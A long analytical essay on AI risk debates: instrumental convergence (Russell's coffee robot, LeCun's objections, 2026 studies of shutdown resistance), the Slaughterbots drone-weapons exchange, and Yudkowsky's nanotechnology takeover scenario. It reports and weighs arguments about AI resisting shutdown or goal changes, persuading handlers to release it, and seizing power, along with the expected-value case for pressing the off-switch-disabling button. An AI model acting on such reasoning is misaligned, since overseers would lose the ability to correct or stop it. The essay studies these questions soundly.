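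Two of Pinker's other points address the argument more directly. He denies that an intelligent system must preserve itself "at all costs", pointing out that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet and that a bee dies when it stings to protect its colony. The iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee refutes the claim as Pinker words it, but it fits Bostrom's account well, in which an agent values survival only so far as survival serves its goal. Russell had been less careful than Bostrom when he told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its existence, which is false of a machine whose goal is to switch itself off.

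Pinker also attacks the success premise. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a brilliant design for a faster processor would still have to manufacture it, in plants that need enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and airlocked clean rooms. Without human cooperation, Pinker concludes, the AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Bostrom's 2003 answer to this kind of objection was that a superintelligence could persuade its handlers to let it out and could invent technologies that we can't foresee. For the first claim he cited only preliminary evidence, an informal experiment by Yudkowsky. For anyone unsure about the success premise, this objection matters more than everything Pinker says about stupidity.

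Philosophers have challenged independence more directly. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considers moral realism, the view that objective moral facts exist. If grasping those facts were enough to make anyone act on them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would presumably behave well. Bostrom replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp or respond to moral facts.

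### Horns, brakes and coffee

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, but intelligence by itself doesn't produce the drive any more than horns do. In orangutans and elephants, dominance seems to follow testosterone more closely than intelligence. In their view, AI systems didn't evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and they can serve whatever goals we set.

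This objection bears on the convergence premise, which would be false if machines sought power and survival only when somebody had given them an instinct for it. But the article rules out only inherited instinct as a source of such behaviour, and never mentions that machines might seek power and survival as a means to other goals. Its claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Bostrom's own independence premise.

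LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down simply because shutdown would stop it making money. Russell then described a toy decision problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He wrote that the robot's best plan is to press the button, and that this involves no hatred or survival instinct.

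Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation that nobody could answer, and within his toy problem he was right. But the result assumes that the robot loses no points by pressing the button.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun for a response. LeCun gave five:

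- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the goal later.
- Even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

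The remark about finished coffee limits the convergence premise, and it is fair for a single errand, at least if further checking has some downside. It is less reassuring about a robot that somebody wants to fetch coffee every morning. The two points about safeguards are reasons to think the faulty goal less likely, and the last two are reasons to doubt that the machine would succeed, although LeCun gave no evidence that the specialist always wins.

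Zador argued that killing humans is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. The risk of retaliation fits easily into Russell's calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off and *q* the chance that pressing the button backfires. The robot expects 1 − *p* if it does nothing and 1 − *q* if it presses, so it presses only when *q* is smaller than *p*. If *q* is 5%, it leaves the human alone. Zador had therefore found a real difference between the toy problem and the world, but the difference shrinks as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation, and a robot that behaves well only because *q* is large may stop behaving well when *q* falls.

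Russell answered that he had been describing the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people are trying to avoid. LeCun replied that a simple term in the objective would prevent the behaviour, and that worrying about its absence was like worrying that someone would build cars without brakes. LeCun is partly right, since any penalty above 0.01 points for harming the human makes pressing the button a bad plan. But the force field harms nobody, so a robot that uses it avoids the penalty and still earns the full point. LeCun also suggested that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would be more domineering. That would weaken the convergence premise, but orangutans are weak evidence about machines that plan.

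Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with our values. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, replied that there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell answered that people build misaligned machines all the time, such as social media systems that maximised clicks. He proposed that AI systems should instead be uncertain about what people want and leave alone anything whose value is unclear.

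Bengio then suggested that the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values, and that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. Zador compared killing everyone to protect the coffee to answering "642 and −638" when asked for two numbers that add up to four, which is correct but unnatural. The comparison works if the robot picks solutions the way people do, but how natural a plan looks makes no difference if the robot picks whichever scores highest.

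The most revealing exchange was about Facebook. LeCun said that we correct misaligned people and companies with laws, and that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as an admission that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, because people had noticed the problem and fixed it. Each was right about a different premise, since the episode is evidence both that people do give systems faulty goals and that they can still change them, at least while the system has no means of resisting.

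Bengio worried that future AI might foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI to set them, much as some training methods use one neural network to evaluate another's output. Bengio answered that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that training hard against a fixed evaluator doesn't work.

Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow)" impossible to modify. Bostrom's theory suggests how that could happen. An agent with a fixed goal will usually achieve less of it if somebody changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Changing the objective works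 on systems that lack this reason or can't act on it, but LeCun never explained in the thread why a superintelligence would be one of them.

### What language models do

LeCun also told Russell that no AI system was really autonomous yet. Systems learned in advance and then carried out their task, he said, and could not invent strategies in the real world. That was a fair description in 2019 but no longer is, as the chess models that hacked their environment illustrate. The convergence premise can therefore now be partly tested.

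People sometimes take it to predict that reinforcement learning, which trains a model directly towards a reward, should make the model more inclined to seek power and avoid shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small model whose developers have released versions from many stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally from rewards that a program gave for answers it could check, as in mathematics and coding. The researchers gave the model the same 76 tasks at 16 points during this training. The tasks gave it chances to do things like evade shutdown, copy itself, or pretend to be aligned, and another language model judged whether such reasoning appeared in its answers.

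This reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. It peaked at 46.1% early in the reward training and fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the first stage and the end of training, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on three. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell between the start and end points, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

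Prolonged training towards a reward did not produce anything like a growing drive for self-preservation, which counts against the simple prediction and gives LeCun some support. The height of the peak is very uncertain, though, because a second automatic judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers there, compared with 69% on average. The study also measured only what the model wrote, not what it would do given the chance. And a model that is rewarded for correct answers to maths problems gains nothing by staying switched on afterwards, so the convergence premise gives little reason to expect a rise here. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may create less pressure towards power-seeking than broader kinds would.

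Language models also differ from the machine Bostrom described in 2003. He applied his argument that a machine would resist changes to its goal to one with a clearly identified top goal. He said the argument need not hold for humans, whose desires compete and who may have no top goal. A language model that has learned from human writing, then from preferences, then from test scores may be closer to the human case. Russell's coffee robot has a single reward by stipulation, but we can't assume that a real system does.

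Tests in which models resisted being shut down provide evidence on the other side. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a 2025 criticism of such results by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who argued that the models may have been dealing with conflicting instructions and had no instrumental goal of their own. The study therefore looks instead for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, such as approving another system's replacement but opposing its own on identical facts. Critics raise a related doubt about tests in which models resort to blackmail.

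The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't quite refute the coffee robot argument, because the robot also resists shutdown only because it is trying to follow an instruction. The useful experiment is to tell the model plainly that shutdown takes priority over the task. If the resistance then disappears, LeCun's simple safeguard works, at least on that model. If it continues, the instruction didn't remove the model's reason for staying on, and confusion is no longer a good explanation.

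## Slaughterbots: a film about drone swarms and its critic

The drones in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film, do exactly what their owners tell them to, so the danger comes from the owners rather than from a machine pursuing the wrong goal, as in the paperclip story. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film within six weeks. He accepted that engineers could build such drones but disputed most of the rest of the story. The war in Ukraine has since tested some of his objections, though not the most important ones.

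### A million drones in a shipping container

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell, who described the coffee robot, explains how he came to make the film. The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva to diplomats from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss such weapons. He argued that a weapon without a human operator can be much smaller and cheaper. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million such quadcopters. Their owner could launch them all at once because none needs supervision. They could also select their victims, such as all the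 males in a city between the ages of 12 and 60.

The American and British delegates didn't like the talk, and newspapers kept illustrating the subject with Terminators. Russell decided he needed his own pictures. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, paid for the film. He showed it at the CCW meeting in November 2017, where the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations, was pressing for a ban.

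In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. News clips then show unidentified attackers using the drones to murder members of the US Congress and students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears and warns against letting machines choose to kill people. *Drone Swarms*, a study for the US Air Force, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

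The threat model behind the story has four steps:

1. A weapon can find and attack people without anyone guiding it.
2. Somebody makes such weapons cheaply and in very large numbers.
3. A few people who want to kill many others get hold of them.
4. Enough of the weapons get past the victims' defences.

The film's argument does not depend on the victims being senators and students. FLI itself used different examples in a 2021 sequel, which Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) describes. In it, the machines killed protesters and police, assassinated scientists and helped with bank robberies. Not all of these examples support the original conclusion, since a bank robber does not need ten thousand drones. The robberies illustrate a weaker claim, that autonomous weapons would make ordinary crime deadlier.

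### Four assumptions

Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he called the film excellent propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He said that it rested on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

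- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these as "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He did not dispute the physics, and a Swiss government drone centre soon confirmed part of it. In April 2018 the centre set off a three-gram charge against a model head and concluded that a real victim would have very little chance of surviving.

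Russell's conclusion that a few people could kill very many rests on weaker assumptions than Scharre's list suggests. Somebody would have to mass-produce the drones, but the manufacturer could intend them for ordinary fighting. Defences could be of some use, as long as they were inadequate against a large enough attack.

Scharre describes a plot in which terrorists get the drones, but Russell says the film leaves the atrocities unattributed. If a dictator's secret police carried them out, nobody would have to steal or smuggle a weapon, and the attackers would already be well organised. Scharre takes this version seriously. In Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he points out that security forces sometimes refuse to fire on their own citizens, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check on dictators. His doubts about terrorists therefore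 do not refute Russell's general conclusion, but they directly answer anyone who took the film as a forecast of terrorist massacres. The film's marketing depended heavily on that fear, and Scharre was entitled to respond to it.

Russell replied in January 2018 with three colleagues from the campaign, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes long extracts from their reply. They called it "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" that a small number of people could launch unlimited numbers of weapons. Autonomy does mean that the number of pilots no longer limits an attack. But somebody still has to build, buy, transport and charge the drones, and it doesn't follow from autonomy that they can do this without limit.

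Scharre ended the exchange in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that their disagreement is as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. This seems a fair account of their remaining disagreement. The outcome depended on what factories, armies, smugglers and diplomats would do, and we can now look at what some of them have done.

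### Mass production, mostly with pilots

Russell and his colleagues argued that mass production had already begun. Their main example was the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, sold with a multi-drone launcher. They conceded that it needed a radio link to an operator. They also mentioned a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. In 2018, the lethal drone in mass production and the autonomous swarm were therefore different machines. The four expected an arms race to combine them.

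The war in Ukraine has shown that drones can be supplied in large numbers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on unmanned warfare, cites a British think tank's 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then set a target of producing one million in 2024, more than eight times the annual losses at that rate. Prices have also fallen to the level that Russell's argument requires. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases with 117 drones, and in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025) the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses an estimate of $300 per drone. At that price, the $25 million order in the film would buy about 83,000 drones.

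These developments support Russell on mass production. Ukraine's programme doesn't contradict Scharre, who doubted only that governments would make *tiny* drones *as weapons of mass destruction*. But if a factory can make a million drones for use against soldiers, its owners' intentions matter much less to Russell's argument than Scharre's wording implies.

Autonomy has developed more slowly. Without it, an attack with ten thousand drones needs ten thousand pilots, so "a few people" can't carry it out. Russell cites a 2021 UN report on Libya, which said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. He takes this as a case of autonomous attack, though "remotely engaged" would also describe a drone with a pilot. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker announced that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Nobody had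 independently verified this when Scharre discussed it in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, but he had no doubt that the necessary technology existed.

Felix Choussat (2026) reported in the AI Frontiers newsletter in July that drone warfare still depended on human pilots. A battlefield drone has to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, see through decoys and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, and Choussat thinks only people can do this for now. Attacking everyone the drone finds is much easier. If he is right, the continued use of pilots in Ukraine is weak evidence about whether somebody could build drones for a massacre. The film's drones fall somewhere in between, because they have to recognise particular people, which is harder than killing at random, but their targets aren't camouflaged.

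### Jamming and chicken wire

In the film, people say they can't defend themselves. Scharre called this a farce. He wrote that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film does include larger drones that blast holes in walls to let the small ones through, and Scharre's answer to those was more layers of defence.

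Russell and his colleagues responded by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940–41. Few populations have had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties the countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than they had been nine months earlier. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a defence always arrives when people need it, but a weaker one to Scharre, who was talking about defences that already existed, against machines very different from bombers.

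The two sides were also answering different questions. Scharre asked whether anything stops a small drone, while Russell's group asked whether anything cheap could protect a whole city. If a defence stops 95% of drones, five get through in an attack of 100 and 500 get through in an attack of 10,000, so a very good defence may still allow a massacre. But this calculation assumes that each drone has its own separate chance of getting through. If a wire screen is too strong for one tiny drone, it is probably too strong for the next thousand. Large numbers can overwhelm a defence that runs out of ammunition or attention, but they are much less useful against a wall. However, walls and screens protect only the people behind them, not a crowd in the street.

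Jamming, one of Scharre's countermeasures, cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons and terrorism, points out that this gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous, since an autonomous drone needs no signal. Jamming therefore encourages the development Scharre was trying to put in perspective. Armies can also get around jamming while keeping the pilot, as both sides in Ukraine do with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

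Two large attacks support Russell's side, because they show that a rich or heavily armed state can fail to stop a cheap attack even on things it badly wants to protect. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* recounts how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences in September 2019 and hit its oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The strike halved the country's output of crude oil and gas. Schneier estimates that Ukraine's attack of June 2025 used about $35,000 worth of drones against aircraft worth $7 billion. But oil plants and parked bombers are large, immobile and out in the open. Nobody has yet sent thousands of palm-sized drones against people who could go indoors and shut the windows, so both Scharre's confidence in chicken wire and the film's portrayal of people as helpless remain untested.

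### From thirteen drones to eighteen

In his critique of the film, Scharre wrote that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He doubted only that they could get military-grade weapons in bulk and use them all together. More than two years before the film, in an article that CNAS (2015) excerpted, he had predicted that the technology behind swarms would be widely available and that non-state groups might adopt it more eagerly than the US military.

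Russell and his colleagues answered Scharre's first doubt by arguing that the drones would be affordable. They expected mass-produced drones to cost less than AK-47 rifles, and thought that ISIS's 2015 budget, which they put at $2 billion, would probably pay for millions of them if a black market sold them. That is correct if each drone costs less than $1,000. But Scharre disputed that a black market would offer them, and the size of ISIS's budget doesn't show that one would.

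Libya provides somewhat better evidence for Russell's view. One side in its civil war obtained the Kargu drones despite a complete UN arms embargo, so international controls failed to keep an advanced weapon out. However, an army fighting a civil war can obtain weapons far more easily than a terrorist cell can.

Russell's group replied that software would coordinate the drones. A state can send thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, and they argued that a non-state group could match this scale only with autonomous weapons. The argument is strong for flying and aiming the drones, but the conspirators would still have to store, arm and release thousands of explosive devices themselves without the police noticing.

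Around the start of 2018, attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. In his closing piece, Scharre predicted more attacks like these, at larger scales and with greater autonomy, and eventually true swarms. But he thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would make it reasonable to call the drones weapons of mass destruction.

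Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed the attack on the Saudi oil plants the following year. If they carried it out, they had 18 drones, which probably weren't fully autonomous. Russell describes a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets somebody type a command and kill a million people. Neither attack came close to that, and in July 2026 Choussat was still presenting mass killing by drone as a future danger. So far, Scharre has been right about terrorists, but his forecast had no end date, and cheap drones have become much more common since he made it.

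A LessWrong comment on Choussat's article, titled *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* there, suggests that terrorists might not use drones because driving a truck into a crowd or smuggling in a rifle is a simpler way to kill random civilians than buying drones at $500 each. This is persuasive about random killing by small groups, but less so about an attacker who wants to kill particular people, such as the senators in the film. It hardly applies to a government that wants to get rid of an ethnic group and whose soldiers might refuse to carry out the killing.

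### What a treaty would stop

Scharre also objected to the film's remedy, a treaty. He argued that it wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons at home, and that it might not even cover the drones in the film, because they target people fairly selectively. Russell and his colleagues answered that history contradicts his claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. Russell's favourite precedent is biological weapons. American scientists warned in the 1960s that these would become a cheap means of mass killing. President Nixon came to believe that they would reduce American security and gave them up in 1969, and an international ban followed.

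The possibility of homemade weapons is a weak objection to a treaty if the danger depends on mass production. A ban that closed the factories would stop the mass production that Russell's argument requires, even if hobbyists kept building weapons at home. A better objection comes from the war in Ukraine, where factories make piloted drones by the hundred thousand. A ban on autonomy wouldn't cover these drones, and Scharre describes the remaining technical step to full autonomy as small. Inspectors might find it very hard to tell which drones were fully autonomous.

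In 2019, Tegmark brought together supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, who considered a compromise that partly avoids this problem. States would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Armies could keep autonomous submarines and tanks, but not tiny drones for killing people. Russell considers this better than nothing, though he worries that manufacturers would keep pushing at the limit and that a black market would develop for weapons below it.

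A person can also accept the danger without expecting treaties to help. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, estimated that such drones would be easy to mass-produce and that civilians would have only limited defences. The writer thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to prepare for malicious use of swarms.

The CCW talks began in 2014 and make decisions by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept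 the word "negotiate" in the final report. Government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this outcome a significant step forward, while Tegmark called it an empty agreement.

The outcome is bad news for anyone who hoped that governments would restrain these weapons before they spread. It does little to support Scharre's claim that a ban wouldn't work, because there is no treaty to test the claim against. The lack of a treaty also hasn't yet led to the massacres in the film.

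## Nanotechnology as the example of how an AI could kill everyone

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI orders its first parts from a laboratory by email, and its weapons then build copies of themselves using air and sunlight. This answers Pinker, who thought that a superintelligence without human helpers would be a brain in a vat because anything it designed would have to come out of a factory, as the drones in *Slaughterbots* do.

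Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnological weapons in his scenario "diamondoid bacteria". Émile Torres, a critic of people who worry about such scenarios, found the phrase "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined whether anyone could build such weapons, and its findings weighed against the scenario. Readers then disagreed about how much the findings should lower anyone's belief in the danger, and arithmetic can settle part of that disagreement.

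### A lower bound

The scenario comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His second point is that a sufficiently intelligent system needs only a modest channel to the outside world to become more powerful than humanity, without relying on human infrastructure. He usually illustrates it like this:

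1. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order.
2. It bribes or persuades somebody, who has no idea that the client is an AI, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds the real machines.
4. These machines run on sunlight, copy themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world on the wind and hide in people's blood.
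5. They all strike at the same moment.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model". A human thought of the plan, so a superintelligence would have this plan or a better one. He chose nanotechnology because earlier researchers had analysed in some detail what was physically attainable, and he considered their results "sufficient to carry the point". He therefore offered the scenario as enough to establish his claim, but didn't say it was necessary. If the plan fails, the claim loses that support but may have others. MIRI's list includes some, such as an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or one that manipulates people as if they were machinery.

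Still, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example has to be feasible to serve as a lower bound on what an AI could do. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on paperclips in this way, because he picked them as an arbitrary example.

Nanotechnology also appears in a second argument on the list. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever first builds a safe AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is a swarm of nanomachines that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He concludes that any AI powerful enough for the task is also powerful enough to be deadly. Another drastic act could serve as the example without changing the argument, provided it was about as hard.

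### Two carbon atoms on a diamond

titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a tweet that Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021. It isn't a scientific term, but there is real research behind it, into what its practitioners call diamond mechanosynthesis. Chemists ordinarily make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them bump into one another at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would press each atom or small group of atoms into its exact place. Eric Drexler, who championed the idea in a 1991 thesis, hoped that such tools would lead to a nanofactory able to make almost anything, including another nanofactory. Diamond and similar materials appealed to his followers because they are strong and stiff enough for very small moving parts.

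Two of those followers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, started a collaboration in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then assemble complicated structures, then do this in many places at once, and finally make the nanofactory itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

Almost all of their work was theoretical. One paper simulated the first task, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdrawing the tool. A bricklayer grips a brick by friction and then lets go, but friction doesn't really exist between single atoms, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away. The carbon pair sticks to the surface readily, but when the tool withdraws,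 pulling the pair off again takes less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulation, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal thought unlikely but couldn't rule out. Two of the tools would also fuse if their loads touched, which is a problem because the tools are meant to work in enormous numbers.

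The only experimental group to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had criticised the whole idea in detail in 2004. The group began work in 2008, spent ten months on diamond, and got a few blurred images of the surface. Without a sharp image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The images come from a microscope that scans the surface with a fine tip, and the tip keeps losing its atomic sharpness. On silicon, an experimenter can restore it by pushing the tip into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. The group switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon on diamond.

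Moriarty told titotal that Yudkowsky's scenario was a "long, long, loooong way" off. In 1990, researchers at IBM had used a scanning probe to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms, but 33 years later nobody had used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever came. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed they would arrive no later than 2010.

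titotal concluded that nanomachinery of Drexler's kind would not be "an effective plan for the adversaries of humanity". That is a verdict on one weapon, and the article doesn't extend it to AI risk as a whole. Another writer, who considers any worry about self-replicating nanobots a waste of time, said outright that a superintelligence might still have plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

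### Thinking and measuring

Everything in this history happened at the speed of human scientists, but Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence. In MIRI's list, he mocks critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and notes that they became quieter after an AI system called AlphaFold 2 largely did it. That is a fair reason to be cautious about declaring a problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and no such archive exists for tools that place atoms on diamond.

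titotal expected measurement to remain the slow part. Exact quantum calculations are far too expensive, so simulations rely on approximations, and somebody has to check these in a laboratory. That means ordering parts, preparing samples and working out why the last attempt failed. He limited this analysis to roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He then added a few more tentative paragraphs about much more advanced AI. In 2023 he mainly used AI to help with code and bureaucratic applications, a description that has dated faster than his remarks about preparing samples.

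Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that the article missed the main question, whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, or 95% if any material is allowed. He thought it about 50% likely that we would see something of the kind, but only 5% likely that it would be diamondoid, because a merely adequate material would probably come first. In contrast, titotal gave the diamondoid version at most a 10% chance of being possible even in principle. While titotal was over 95% confident that something self-replicating could be more impressive than bacteria, he had no idea how much more. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50% and suspected titotal of doing the same.

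Both of them, then, doubted that anyone would build the diamond machines, and Kokotajlo treated diamond as an incidental detail. A commenter called Muireall gave a reason to doubt that it was incidental. The supposed advantage of diamond was that stiff parts could work with atomic precision. In softer machines, parts would drift, steps would sometimes fail, and the whole system would need constant repair, much as a living cell does. A substitute for diamond may therefore be another form of biology. It could still be very dangerous, but the analysis Yudkowsky relied on did not cover it.

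The two also disagreed about who would do the laboratory work. titotal pointed out that human assistants work at human speed, and that an automated laboratory would itself take people years to build. Kokotajlo imagined the superintelligences in charge of an obedient nation, whose people would do the work for them. titotal replied that somebody in this nation would surely tell the rest of the world, and joked that AIs able to prevent this by mind control wouldn't need nanotechnology. But the joke also counts against titotal's position, because an AI in command of a country would be a grave danger even if it never built a nanobot. Kokotajlo said that if the work took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over.

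In a separate exchange, one reader imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking about the problem for a billion years without being able to run any useful experiments. He gave them about a 40% chance of success. Another commenter, who ran a molecular nanotechnology company, gave them no chance and compared their task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. The comparison is too strong, because the engineers could use the laws of physics to work out a great deal about atoms, which they couldn't do for his fingers. But the disagreement does depend on whether existing measurements contain enough information to design the machines.

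### Steel beams and Scotch tape

Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023. He wrote that he had mostly switched from saying "diamondoid" bacteria to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond structures. A covalent bond is a strong bond that atoms form by sharing electrons.

The new name led to a second dispute. titotal answered with another article, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, which pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. For some fifteen years, and in a TED talk, Yudkowsky had contrasted strong covalent bonds with the weak forces that supposedly hold proteins together, which he likened to static cling. But a protein is itself a long chain held together by covalent bonds. A mixture of forces keeps the chain folded. Some of these are weak, though in certain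 proteins they include further covalent bonds. A typical covalent bond takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break, compared with about ten for a hydrogen bond and only about 0.4 to four for the van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky named.

Yudkowsky replied that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape have the strength of the tape. This is a reasonable defence of what he meant, and a protein engineer in the thread had understood him that way, but it doesn't make the original sentences true. He also conceded that bone doesn't fit the explanation well. Its bonds are about as strong as those in diamond, and it breaks because it is full of fault lines. He argued that animals don't have diamond bones because evolution reaches new designs only through small changes that are each useful at the time, while an engineer can change several parts at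 once.

titotal's count of bonds had a weakness of its own. He had estimated that about 90% of the bonds in one folded sheet of protein were covalent, and an organic chemist who broadly agreed with him objected that such counts mean little, since a long row of weak bonds can hold better than a single strong one.

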